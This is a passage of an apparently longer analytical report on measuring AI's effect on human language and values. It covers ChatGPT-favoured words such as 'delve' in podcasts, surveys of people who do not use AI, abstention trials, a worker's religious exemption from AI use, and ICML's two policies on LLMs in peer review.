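AI still influences a community that organises itself against it. Teitelbaum's instruction to report AI users, for example, is an obligation that wouldn't exist without AI. The belief that toil in study has worth is centuries old, but sermons, school talks and a special fast might well make members value it more than they did in 2020. If so, surveys would show Haredim and outsiders moving apart on the value of effort, partly because Haredim had reacted to AI.

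Reaction and leakage can also cancel out in a community's average. Suppose AI lowers support for some value by 12 points among the 30% of a community who use it, while campaigning against AI raises support by 5 points among the other 70%. Average support falls by only 0.1 points, so the community looks insulated even though AI has changed the views of both groups.

A researcher could look for a reaction to the campaign by checking whether opinion within the community had become more divided, and by asking about values the campaign does not address. If attitudes to study and companionship harden after the sermons but attitudes to something like honesty in business do not change, reaction is the more likely explanation, because a general change in Haredi life would probably have affected both.

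## ChatGPT's vocabulary in everyday speech: influence on people who do not use AI

Bans and filters act on devices, so they can't stop AI from influencing a holdout through other people. To measure this influence, researchers need a recognisable trace of AI in people's speech. Early versions of ChatGPT provided one by using certain words, most famously "delve", far more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in podcasts. The current version of the study covers episodes up to April 2026.

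### Finding unscripted talk and scoring words

A person who says "delve" in unprepared conversation must have it in her own vocabulary, whereas a "delve" in an essay may have come from a chatbot. The team therefore started with about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes and kept those in which at least two people took turns to talk. To identify scripted exchanges, three assistants who didn't know the study's purpose rated clips by listening for "ums", repetitions and corrections. The team trained a classifier on the ratings of 399 episodes, and it was right about 90% of the time. Removing the scripted episodes left 824,634, or 737,083 hours. The team had noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts in 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software, so it transcribed all the remaining episodes with the same program.

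To find out which words ChatGPT prefers, the team asked several GPT models to polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. A word's GPT score compares the share of documents containing it before and after this editing:

GPT score = ln[p(GPT) / (1 − p(GPT))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

A score of zero means the models neither favour nor avoid the word. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early free version of ChatGPT, multiplied the odds of "delve" in scientific abstracts by about 380. If one human abstract in 1,000 contained the word, about 28% of the edited versions would.

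### A control made of other words

"Delve" might have become more common without ChatGPT, and no comparable group of English-speaking podcasters went without it. The team therefore built a synthetic control, like the one for Italy during its ChatGPT block, but out of words instead of countries. For "delve" the procedure was:

1. Exclude the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning, because people who say "delve" more may say its synonyms less.
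2. Keep only the half of the remaining words whose GPT scores are nearest zero.
3. Choose the 100 whose use had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
4. Find the weighted average of these words that best tracks "delve" over those six years, then continue it past the release date.

The resulting control is a weighted average of 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up the rest. It helps that these words are unrelated to "delve", because ChatGPT had no obvious reason to change how often people said them. The estimated effect is the gap between "delve" and this average after ChatGPT's release.

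To test whether such a gap could arise by chance, the team repeated the procedure for the 100 other words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favoured it. The gap between "delve" and its control after ChatGPT's release, relative to the gap before it, was larger than for any of the other words. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

The method assumes that nobody changed their speech in anticipation of ChatGPT, that the words' frequencies would have kept moving together without it, and that ChatGPT didn't affect how often people said the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the last assumption. This is the same leakage problem that affects comparison groups of people. If ChatGPT also made people say "arc" and "dose" more often, the estimate for "delve" would be too low.

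In return, people picking up ChatGPT's words from each other no longer spoils the comparison. The study could detect ChatGPT's influence even if it had reached every speaker in the sample. But the result is an average over all speakers, so it doesn't show how much of the change occurred among people who never use AI.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

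| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| All categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise in "delve" is clear only in science and technology. By 2026 the word had fallen below its control everywhere, but only the fall in the sample of all categories is larger than chance would easily explain. Oddly, the estimate for sports podcasts dropped without having risen. Perhaps articles and jokes about "delve" made people avoid a word they had never adopted, or perhaps a control fitted to the years before 2022 had become unreliable by 2026.

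The evidence covers many words. Among the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, the use of 28 accelerated in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount, while two credibly slowed. On average, their growth increased by about 7% a year relative to their controls, and use of the median word peaked at about 50% above its control. The average increase was smaller among words with lower GPT scores. When the team repeated the analysis using each of 28 earlier dates as a false release date, the acceleration disappeared.

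Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer in speech, but *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that they did in scientific papers, where plain words such as "good" and "happen" are declining. If podcasters were mostly reading AI-written text aloud, their use of such words would probably have fallen too, so this contrast is some evidence that speakers had picked up new words themselves.

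Spoken use of "delve" began to fall in mid-2024, when OpenAI made GPT-4o free and people were learning to see the word as a sign of AI. Newer models also used it less, and GPT-5 uses it less than people do. Some speakers were probably avoiding the word, because hearing it less often could explain a return to its old level but not a fall below it. Other words that ChatGPT overused, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed above their controls.

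Like the Haredi campaigns against AI, this reversal is a reaction to AI. It makes the date of a comparison matter. A study that measured "delve" only when its use had fallen back to the control's level would have found no effect, although ChatGPT had first raised the word's use and then probably helped make it unfashionable. The same could happen with an opinion that people come to associate with chatbots.

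### A smaller study with no control

Anderson and colleagues compared episodes of 17 podcasts from before and after 2022, 22.1 million words in all. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while 87 synonyms became about 3% more common, a change that could be due to chance. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the estimate from the larger study. But speakers said it only about 30 times in the earlier episodes and 50 times in the later ones, so the increase wasn't statistically significant.

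The two studies' results differ for other words. In Anderson and colleagues' data, use of "crucial" fell significantly, by 25%, and use of "groundbreaking" fell by 41%, though not significantly. In the larger study, use of both words accelerated. Changes of topic may explain part of the difference. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each period, but Lex Fridman's show, which often covers AI, supplies about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that use of "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI.

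Anderson and colleagues write that "there is no counterfactual" and decline to attribute the change to AI. Many of the words were already becoming more popular before 2022, so LLMs may have amplified an existing trend. The synthetic control addresses much of this objection because it accounts for each word's earlier trend. But it doesn't follow individual speakers over a long period and record how much AI text they encounter, how much they use AI themselves, and how their vocabulary changes, which Anderson and colleagues say a stronger causal claim would need.

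### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking with a chatbot can change the words a person uses. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that was randomly assigned one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", and always used it. Participants then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

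Random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the change, but it is less certain how deep the change went. The players were describing the pictures for an imagined later player of the same game, so some may have kept to what seemed to be the game's vocabulary. When asked directly which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. The whole test also took place in one sitting, so the effect may have worn off soon afterwards.

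The experiment provides almost no evidence about people who do not use AI, because every player talked with the chatbot and about 96% had used one before. But the effect was about as large as researchers find when people talk with each other, so a player who picked up "mug" from the chatbot could plausibly pass it on to someone else. The team could have tested this by having each player talk afterwards with a person who had never talked with the chatbot.

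### Has anyone measured non-users?

No published study appears to have measured how the vocabulary or values of people who never use AI have changed since ChatGPT's release. The podcast data can't show this, because nobody recorded which speakers used AI. If half of them did, and both halves used to say "delve" equally often, an average rise of 44% could mean a rise of 88% among users and none among the others (no leakage), 59% among users and 29% among the others (half leakage), or 44% in both groups (complete leakage).

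Sports podcasters could be a rough stand-in for people with little exposure to AI, but the estimate of their use of "delve" is too imprecise to show whether the word spread to them from science podcasters. The confidence interval runs from 40% below the control to 41% above, which is compatible with almost complete leakage, no leakage, or a strong reaction against the word.

Yakura and colleagues use a simulation to show how words could spread to non-users. It has 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others, who repeatedly copy a randomly chosen neighbour's word. One source never changes its word and talks directly to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. Its word also spreads among speakers it never talks to, which is almost inevitable because the model assumes that everyone copies their neighbours regardless of where a word came from. By a rough calculation from the model's settings,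 a source that reaches only 2% of speakers could eventually raise the share using its word from 10% to about 40%. The simulation gives no evidence of how much words have actually spread to non-users.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a test of second-hand influence on real people. Its 1,155 participants solved puzzles in which accepting early losses led to much larger rewards later. People rarely discover this strategy, but a machine player learned it. In 15 groups, the first generation included three machine players. The second generation could learn from them, but each later generation could learn only from the people in the one before it. The strategy survived to the fifth generation in nine of these groups. In 14 of 15 groups without machines, nobody found it.

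So AI can influence people who have had no contact with it, at least when what it passes on is useful. Participants saw how many points earlier players had won and could choose whom to copy, yet six of the 15 groups still lost the strategy. In an accompanying simulation, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied people at random. A view about what children owe their parents has no score attached, so people may copy it less reliably, or may copy whoever has the most prestige.

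AI's influence could reach a holdout in several everyday ways:

- Conversation with users is plausible, given the podcasts and the experiment, but nobody has measured its effect on non-users.
- News is another route. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that words associated with AI have become more common in news writing while matched words have not, though the change is smaller than in scientific English. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study in which the variety of writing styles in local news, scientific journals and social media dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release.
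- Web pages carry more of AI's vocabulary than they did. Pew Research Center counted 27 words and phrases that AI favours, and their combined use rose from about 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 26 at the start of 2026. The list includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", and the series has no figures from before ChatGPT.
- Schoolbooks and letters from officials reach people who have little choice about reading them. Nobody appears to have counted AI's favourite words in either.
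- Sermons are untested too. Anderson and colleagues expect that rural sermons would show no noticeable change, but they didn't examine any. Yakura and colleagues sampled religious podcasts in a pilot and then dropped them, because only 16% contained enough conversation. A scripted sermon is poor evidence of how a preacher talks, but it still exposes a congregation to whatever helped to write it.

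The linguist Emily Bender thinks AI text is now so common online and in email that nobody can avoid its influence, according to Fortune (2025). Even if she is right, people who do not use AI can still serve as a comparison group if the influence on them is small, so it is important to know how large it is.

A study could begin to answer this question by copying the Fijian research on television, which recorded girls' own viewing and their friends' access to television. Researchers could ask non-users how many of their friends use chatbots, and check whether those with more chatbot-using friends are changing faster. They could also count the words that AI uses unusually often in a holdout community's newsletters and recorded meetings from before and after 2022.

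### From words to values

Finding ChatGPT's vocabulary in a community would be evidence that it isn't insulated from AI, but wouldn't necessarily mean that its values had changed. Someone who starts saying "meticulous" doesn't necessarily care more about careful work. Words may spread more easily than values, since people probably put up little resistance to a new word but may defend a moral belief. Values can also spread without the words, so the absence of AI's vocabulary wouldn't show that a community is insulated. Many Amish people speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home and many Hasidim speak Yiddish, so English words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", would be a poor sign of which ideas had reached them.

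Models trained on the output of earlier models may lose variety, and researchers had hoped that fresh human language would limit the damage. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as "an independent external anchor", but that claim is too strong for their evidence. Their clearest effects involve a few dozen of the 3,535 words they examined, and average growth across the whole vocabulary barely changed. In scientific writing, where LLMs have had a much larger effect, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* puts the number of affected words at slightly over a thousand. The vocabulary of human speech is therefore still mostly, though no longer entirely, independent of AI.

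### Statistical substitutes for a living reference group

Researchers could in principle use synthetic controls to study values, as they have done with the word "delve". They would first score opinions by comparing AI models' answers with people's answers from before 2022. For each opinion that AI favours, they would then build a control from opinions on which models and people already agreed.

Finding suitable comparison opinions would be hard. "Arc" and "delve" have little to do with each other, but someone who changes her mind about caring for parents may also change it about care homes, taxes and women's work. The podcast study also had 72 monthly observations of each word from before ChatGPT, while most surveys of values run once a year at best. With only three or four earlier surveys, many combinations of opinions would match the past results by chance but give different predictions.

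A real comparison group is better where one exists. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies Change.org, a petition website that gave an AI writing tool to some countries before others. Before the tool was introduced, use of the most common words had changed in parallel in the two groups of countries. With the tool available, the share of petition titles containing "implement" rose from under 1% to 4–5%. But the petitions show what people let AI write for them, which may differ from how they talk or think. The comparison also ended once every country had the tool.

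Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, offer a method for websites where humans and AI accounts mix and nobody can tell for certain which is which. It requires only a probability that each account is human. The basic idea is that a change to the website, such as a new kind of post, has an average effect in any large group of accounts of

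q × (effect on humans) + (1 − q) × (effect on AI accounts)

where q is the share of humans in the group. By comparing groups with different shares, researchers can work out what the average would be if q were 1. The full method also allows for accounts influencing each other over time.

In the test, success stories on a simulated dating website raised humans' activity by 0.505 actions per round and lowered that of AI accounts by 0.418. With equal numbers of each, the average effect was 0.043, so an ordinary analysis would have found almost nothing. If accounts did not influence each other, activity would rise by 0.32 in a group that was 80% human and fall by 0.23 in a group that was 20% human. A straight line through those two points reaches 0.505, the effect on humans, at 100% human. In its middle setting, the full method missed the true effect on humans by an average of 0.037. But the same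 LLM played all 200 users, including the "humans", whom it had been told to play as optimists, and the method has not yet been shown to work on real people.

It also relies on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a study of values. Researchers must assign the change at random, the groups must be large, and every account must stay either human or AI throughout. But an AI user is a human whose opinions AI may have partly shaped, and someone who starts using ChatGPT halfway through a study becomes more exposed as it goes on.

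Even if all of this worked, Overman and colleagues would be estimating how an intervention affects humans while the AI accounts are still there, not what people would value had there been no AI. Researchers could try to adapt the method by replacing "probably human" with "probably not influenced by AI". But to estimate that probability, they would first need some people they knew AI had not influenced, and those people would already be a reference population.

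## Individuals who refuse AI: who they are and what refusal costs

In a February survey of 5,119 American adults, 51% said they never use a chatbot (Pew Research Center, *Why don't people use chatbots?*, 2026). Non-users are therefore by far the largest group that researchers could compare with AI users. Unlike the Amish or the Haredim, they belong to no particular community, and they already answer ordinary surveys. Most just haven't taken to chatbots, but a smaller number refuse on principle, and their principles make them hard to use as a comparison group.

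### Who doesn't use AI

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, break the same survey down by group:

| US adults | Ever use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 50% |

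Comparing all users with all non-users would largely mean comparing younger, richer people with older, poorer ones. Politics would skew the comparison less, since supporters of both parties use chatbots about equally.

In Europe, people with more formal education are also more likely to use generative AI. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used it in the three months before a 2025 survey. The share was 49% among people with a high level of formal education and 22% among those with little or none. The survey covered around 330,000 people and was the first in which Eurostat asked about generative AI (Our World in Data, 2026). Eurostat's non-users may include people who tried a chatbot a year earlier and gave it up, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Pew's.

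Religion doesn't seem to keep most American believers away from AI. Barna, a firm that studies American religion, found in November 2025 that 44% of practising Christians used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all US adults. The survey was online, so it probably missed many people who avoid computers, and Barna did the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Still, the result suggests that the Amish and Haredi restrictions are exceptional among religious people.

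Many people who never use a chatbot still read what AI writes. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. Even if everyone in the last two groups were among the 51% of adults who never use a chatbot, the other 11% would be people who read the summaries. At least a fifth of non-users therefore read AI's output directly, not counting any influence through friends or the news.

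### Refusing, not needing and not knowing how

Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, worry about personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%. Only 3% gave fear of other people's judgment as a major reason. Forty percent of non-users said they were not at all likely to start in the next 12 months. That is about a fifth of all adults and probably an upper limit on the share who are committed refusers, because it includes people who are merely uninterested.

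How common a motive appears to be depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Eurostat reported people's main reason for not using AI, 7% named privacy or security and 64% saw no need for the tools. Spain's national statistics office, INE, allowed several reasons, and 43.8% of non-users included privacy, security or protection. In Pew's survey, 79% called worry about personal information a major or minor reason. The surveys cover different countries, but national differences are unlikely to explain a range from 7% to 79%. Someone who has no use for a chatbot can sincerely agree that it also threatens her privacy, even if she would ignore the same threat in an app she wanted.

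Workplace surveys come closer to measuring refusal, because they can leave out people whose employers don't offer AI. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports on Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees. In organisations that provide AI, 43% of employees who never use it say they are ethically opposed to it, compared with 25% of those who use it infrequently. Among the non-users, 46% prefer to keep working as they do now, and 39% don't believe AI can help with their work. People could give more than one reason, so some who cited ethics may mainly prefer their current way of working.

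People who have never had a reason to use a chatbot are more useful for measuring AI's influence than people who refuse on principle. Like the residents of Notel, who lacked television by accident, they may be without AI for reasons that have little to do with their values. But they also have little reason to keep abstaining once their phones, banks and employers all offer them chatbots.

### A difference made by selection alone

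Suppose that 30% of people believe everyone should reach moral decisions unaided, and that AI has no effect whatever on this belief. At first, 20% of the people who hold it abstain from AI, as do 5% of everyone else. A few years later abstaining has become much harder, and the shares have fallen to 4% and 0.5%. In a population of 10,000:

| | Early survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who hold the belief | 3,000 | 3,000 |
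| Believers who abstain | 600 | 120 |
| Others who abstain | 350 | 35 |
| Abstainers who hold the belief | 63% | 77% |
| AI users who hold the belief | 27% | 29% |

Nobody has changed their mind, yet support for the belief rises between the surveys by 14 points among abstainers and by about 3 among users. The 795 people who took up AI in that time were more likely to hold the belief than existing users and less likely than those who kept abstaining, so their move raised the average in both groups. A difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly suggest that AI reduced support by between 11 and 12 points. In both surveys, abstainers are more than twice as likely as users to hold the belief, which is just as misleading if read as evidence that AI erodes it.

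Researchers could prevent this mistake by following the same individuals and keeping each person in their original group. Support would then stay at 63% in one group and 27% in the other, and the estimated effect would correctly be zero. However, 84% of the original abstainers would be using AI by the second survey, so if AI did affect the belief, most of the reference group would have experienced that effect too.

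The example assumes that people with a strong reason to abstain hold out longest. This seems likely when abstaining becomes hard. But the last abstainers might instead be people in manual jobs who never needed a chatbot, in which case the group's views would look more ordinary over time.

### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters routinely correct samples that contain too many old people or too few graduates by giving each person's answers more or less weight. This works well if age or education is the only reason abstainers' values differ from other people's. Suppose half the population is over 50, and 40% of the older half hold a certain belief, compared with 20% of the younger half. If 15% of older people and 5% of younger people abstain, regardless of their beliefs, then 35% of abstainers hold the belief. Weighting the two age groups equally brings the figure back to the true 30%.

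Suppose instead that people abstain because of the belief itself, and that in both age groups believers abstain at the earlier rate of 20% and others at 5%. Among abstainers, 50% of the younger people and 73% of the older people then hold the belief. Weighting the age groups equally gives 61%, hardly better than the uncorrected 63%, and weighting by education or income as well wouldn't help much. Believers are overrepresented among abstainers within each age group, and researchers could detect this only if they knew how common the belief was among people who don't abstain.

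A survey taken before people had access to chatbots could show what abstainers used to believe. Researchers could then weight abstainers by their earlier answers, so that 30% of the weighted group started out with the belief, and track how it changed. But two people who both ticked "agree" in 2021 may have held the belief with different strength. The one who later refused AI probably held it more firmly, so her view would have been less likely to change whether or not she used AI.

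Personality could cause a similar problem. *Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models* (Petrova, 2026) describes research linking personality traits to how often people use chatbots. Census records don't contain personality scores, so reweighting to match the census can't correct for these differences.

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate a randomised trial by adjusting survey data on US adults for many characteristics at once. They found no association between using generative AI and later depressive symptoms. Since nobody assigned people to use AI or not, a difference between users and non-users that the survey didn't measure could have hidden an effect.

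### Assigning abstention by lot

The most direct solution is to choose the abstainers at random. If researchers picked 950 people this way from the invented population and persuaded them all to give up AI, about 30% would hold the belief, give or take three points. Any trait that made people more likely to refuse AI, even one nobody had thought to measure, would be about equally common in the two groups.

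Such trials are modelled on research on Facebook. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for about $100, and randomly chose some of them to do so just before the 2018 midterm elections. People who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They reported slightly greater well-being, knew less about the news, and became less polarised on political issues. They also used Facebook less after the trial ended.

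The finding on political views is the closest to values, but a much larger trial didn't reproduce it. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and another team randomly assigned some of 19,857 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The effects on polarisation were close to zero, and the trial was large enough to measure them precisely. Both results could be right, since the two elections differed in many ways, but the second is a good reason not to rely heavily on one trial of a few weeks.

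*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applied the same design to AI. Its 2,895 participants mainly used ChatGPT, for at least 15 minutes a day, and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI assistants. After matching the groups on how heavily and for how long they had used ChatGPT, the researchers randomly assigned participants to abstain for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked AI websites, and the team recorded anyone who sent a message anyway. As the title indicates, abstaining made people less lonely and led them to socialize more. Two weeks after the final survey, the team asked whether the changes had lasted.

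The trial is better evidence than any comparison of volunteers, and it fits Tappin's point that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. People who stopped asking ChatGPT for help may have asked a friend instead. But the trial concerned well-being and social behaviour, and its sample excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI. Those may be the people AI affects most.

A trial of values might also have to be larger. If 2,895 people were split evenly between two groups and about half of them held an opinion, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be nearly 4 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a one-point shift from a single survey, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. Asking everyone the same questions before the trial would reduce that number, perhaps by more than half, because people's earlier answers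 predict much of their later ones.

### Why a fortnight isn't a life without AI

Someone who stops using AI for two weeks keeps whatever she learned from it and may have lost habits she had before. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* describes an experiment in which 350 Americans worked on fraction problems. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot built on GPT-5 until the researchers cut off their access partway through. They then got far fewer answers right, and many gave up. The same thing happened in an experiment with 670 people. Frustration at losing a tool in the middle of a test may explain part of this, but the results show that taking AI away from people doesn't immediately return them to the state of people who never had it.

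Short trials and the Italian block can both miss lasting changes in values. If a man's view of what he owes his father has changed, two weeks without ChatGPT probably won't change it back.

Abstainers in a trial also live among people who still use AI. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop AI output from reaching abstainers through colleagues or search results. If nobody in a town had AI, people might visit the library more, know different neighbours and expect different things of a doctor. One person giving up AI for two weeks doesn't bring about those changes. Abstainers who know the trial will end can also postpone whatever they would have asked a chatbot.

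Longer trials would help with some of this, but they would have to compensate people for a loss that grows over time. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied 11 South Korean knowledge workers who depended on LLMs and agreed to go without them for just four days while keeping a diary. The researchers thought this might cause stress at work and told participants they could quit at any time. At $40 a week, paying someone to abstain for ten years would cost about $21,000, and people who could accept that sum as compensation for the effect on their careers would again be an unusual group.

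### What refusal costs at work

For many people, the main disadvantage of refusing AI is at work, and some employers have made this explicit. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, that performance reviews would ask about it, and that teams would have to show why AI couldn't do a job before hiring someone. Other employers rely on encouragement. In Gallup's survey, among employees whose organisations provide AI, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports it used it frequently, compared with 44% of the rest. Managers may also give more support to teams that already find AI useful, so encouragement may not explain the whole gap.

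The output a refuser forgoes varies greatly by job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve about 15% more problems per hour. Novices gained the most, while the most experienced agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge what they would lose by abstaining.

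In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but their earnings and recorded hours had not changed detectably. A Danish worker who had refused AI up to that point would therefore have lost little or nothing in wages. The data end in 2024, however, and missed promotions or dismissals for refusing AI may take longer to show.

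Whether a business can keep refusing AI depends partly on how much AI lowers its rivals' costs. A common argument is that every firm has to adopt AI once its rivals do, and Amish business owners have argued in much the same way about computers and the internet. Suppose a firm that edits grant applications charges $100 for a job that costs it $92. AI cuts the cost of writing by 30%, and writing makes up a fifth of the firm's costs, so rivals who use AI save 6%, or about $5.50 per job. If they pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to $94.50, and the firm without AI still makes $2.50 per job, down from $8. If AI instead cut half of all costs by 30%, rivals could charge about $86 and keep their usual profit, and the firm without AI would lose nearly $6 per job.

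So the pressure depends on how much of the work AI can do and how much of the saving reaches customers. Some customers may also pay more for work done without AI. AI's mistakes reduce the saving too. A lawyer who tried AI for legal research told Fortune (2026) that it made up information, even in tools designed for lawyers.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure has been weak so far. According to Fortune's account of the Gallup survey, about half of US employees use AI at work once a year or never. Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work* mentions reports that American companies outside the big technology firms aren't seeing financial returns from AI. This means that in many trades a firm or a worker could still refuse AI in 2026 without obvious harm. The argument could still hold, because it is about what happens after rivals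 have adopted AI and learned to profit from it.

### David Durman's exemption

David Durman, a 45-year-old research administrator at the University of Kentucky, edits grant applications and checks them for compliance. His employer is enthusiastic about AI, and in April 2026 it publicised a Microsoft video about its campus-wide use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (University of Kentucky, 2026). According to *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026), Durman asked for a religious exemption after the university began encouraging staff to use AI, and it approved his request on 25 September. The university had not required him to use AI, but he applied because he was afraid that one day it would.

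Durman is a humanist, so his ethics centre on human well-being and don't depend on a god. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects employees' religious beliefs, and federal courts have treated humanism as a religion for such purposes. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes him as the first humanist to receive an exemption from using AI under that law. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer in North Carolina, had obtained one from her employer in May, and news of an exemption like hers prompted Durman's request.

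He objects to generative AI but not to tools such as autocorrect. In WVXU's *Why a University of Kentucky administrator sought one of the first religious exemptions* (2026), he says that to do good for himself and others, he has to be in command of his own faculties and of how he reaches moral conclusions. He also objects to AI's effects on jobs, the environment and human creativity.

An employer can refuse an exemption that would cause it undue hardship. Higher Ed Dive's *U of Kentucky grants employee religious exemption from AI use* explains that, since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, undue hardship has meant a substantial burden in the context of the whole business. The university's equal opportunity office found no undue burden on Durman's department, but a spokesman said the university may review accommodations as technology and jobs change. The law therefore protects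 refusal best while it places little burden on the employer. If the department reorganised its work around AI, or had to hire someone else to do part of Durman's job, the same request might fail.

The employee's belief must also be sincere, as the law professor Douglas Laycock points out in TechRadar's *Humanist wins ‘first of its kind’ religious exemption from using AI*. The law firm Seyfarth advises employers to check whether an objection rests on a factual mistake about how the workplace uses AI, because if it does, there may be no real conflict. The firm adds that some employees now use AI to draft their requests.

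If more employers made AI compulsory, these rules would strengthen self-selection. A worker with a religious or comparable objection could apply for an exemption, but one who merely prefers her own way of working could not. The office workers who still abstained would increasingly be people with firm convictions, as in the invented example where the share of believers among abstainers rose from 63% to 77%.

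Exempt workers wouldn't be well insulated from AI either. Durman still has to attend meetings and cooperate with colleagues who use AI, and to submit material to AI tools when necessary. He switches off the AI features in Microsoft's and Adobe's programs where he can and tries to ignore the rest. A survey of people like him would probably find strong support for thinking for oneself, but they refused AI because they already held that value.

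## Bans on AI in peer review, courts, exams and newsrooms

An institution can keep AI out of one task, whoever performs it, whereas David Durman avoids AI himself in an office where other people use it. Because the ban covers only that task, people can accept it and still use AI elsewhere, so it needn't attract only committed refusers. But someone who reviews a paper or judges a case without AI may have talked to a chatbot earlier that day.

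### Two policies for reviewers

The best-documented ban of this kind applied to reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In computer science, major conferences do much of the work that journals do elsewhere. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers review them, and area chairs read the reviews and recommend which papers to accept. In 2025 the conference had prohibited reviewers from using LLMs. For 2026, ICML adopted two policies:

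- Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
- Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors could require Policy A for their paper or allow either policy. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned each of them one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Papers that required Policy A went only to reviewers assigned to it, while other papers could have reviewers under either policy. Authors who required Policy A also had to be willing to review under it.

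*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers wanted to keep human assessment central and respect authors who didn't want their papers fed to an LLM, without alienating reviewers who already relied on one. Of 74 past reviewers they had asked to choose between similar policies, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use.

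The ban was less popular when the real reviewers chose. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% preferred Policy A (the ban), 34% preferred Policy B, and half were happy with either. About 63% worked under Policy A, so no more than about a quarter of those had asked for it. The ban on one task therefore covered thousands of people who were largely indifferent to it, whereas a community of people who refuse AI could not include them.

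### How many reviewers broke the ban

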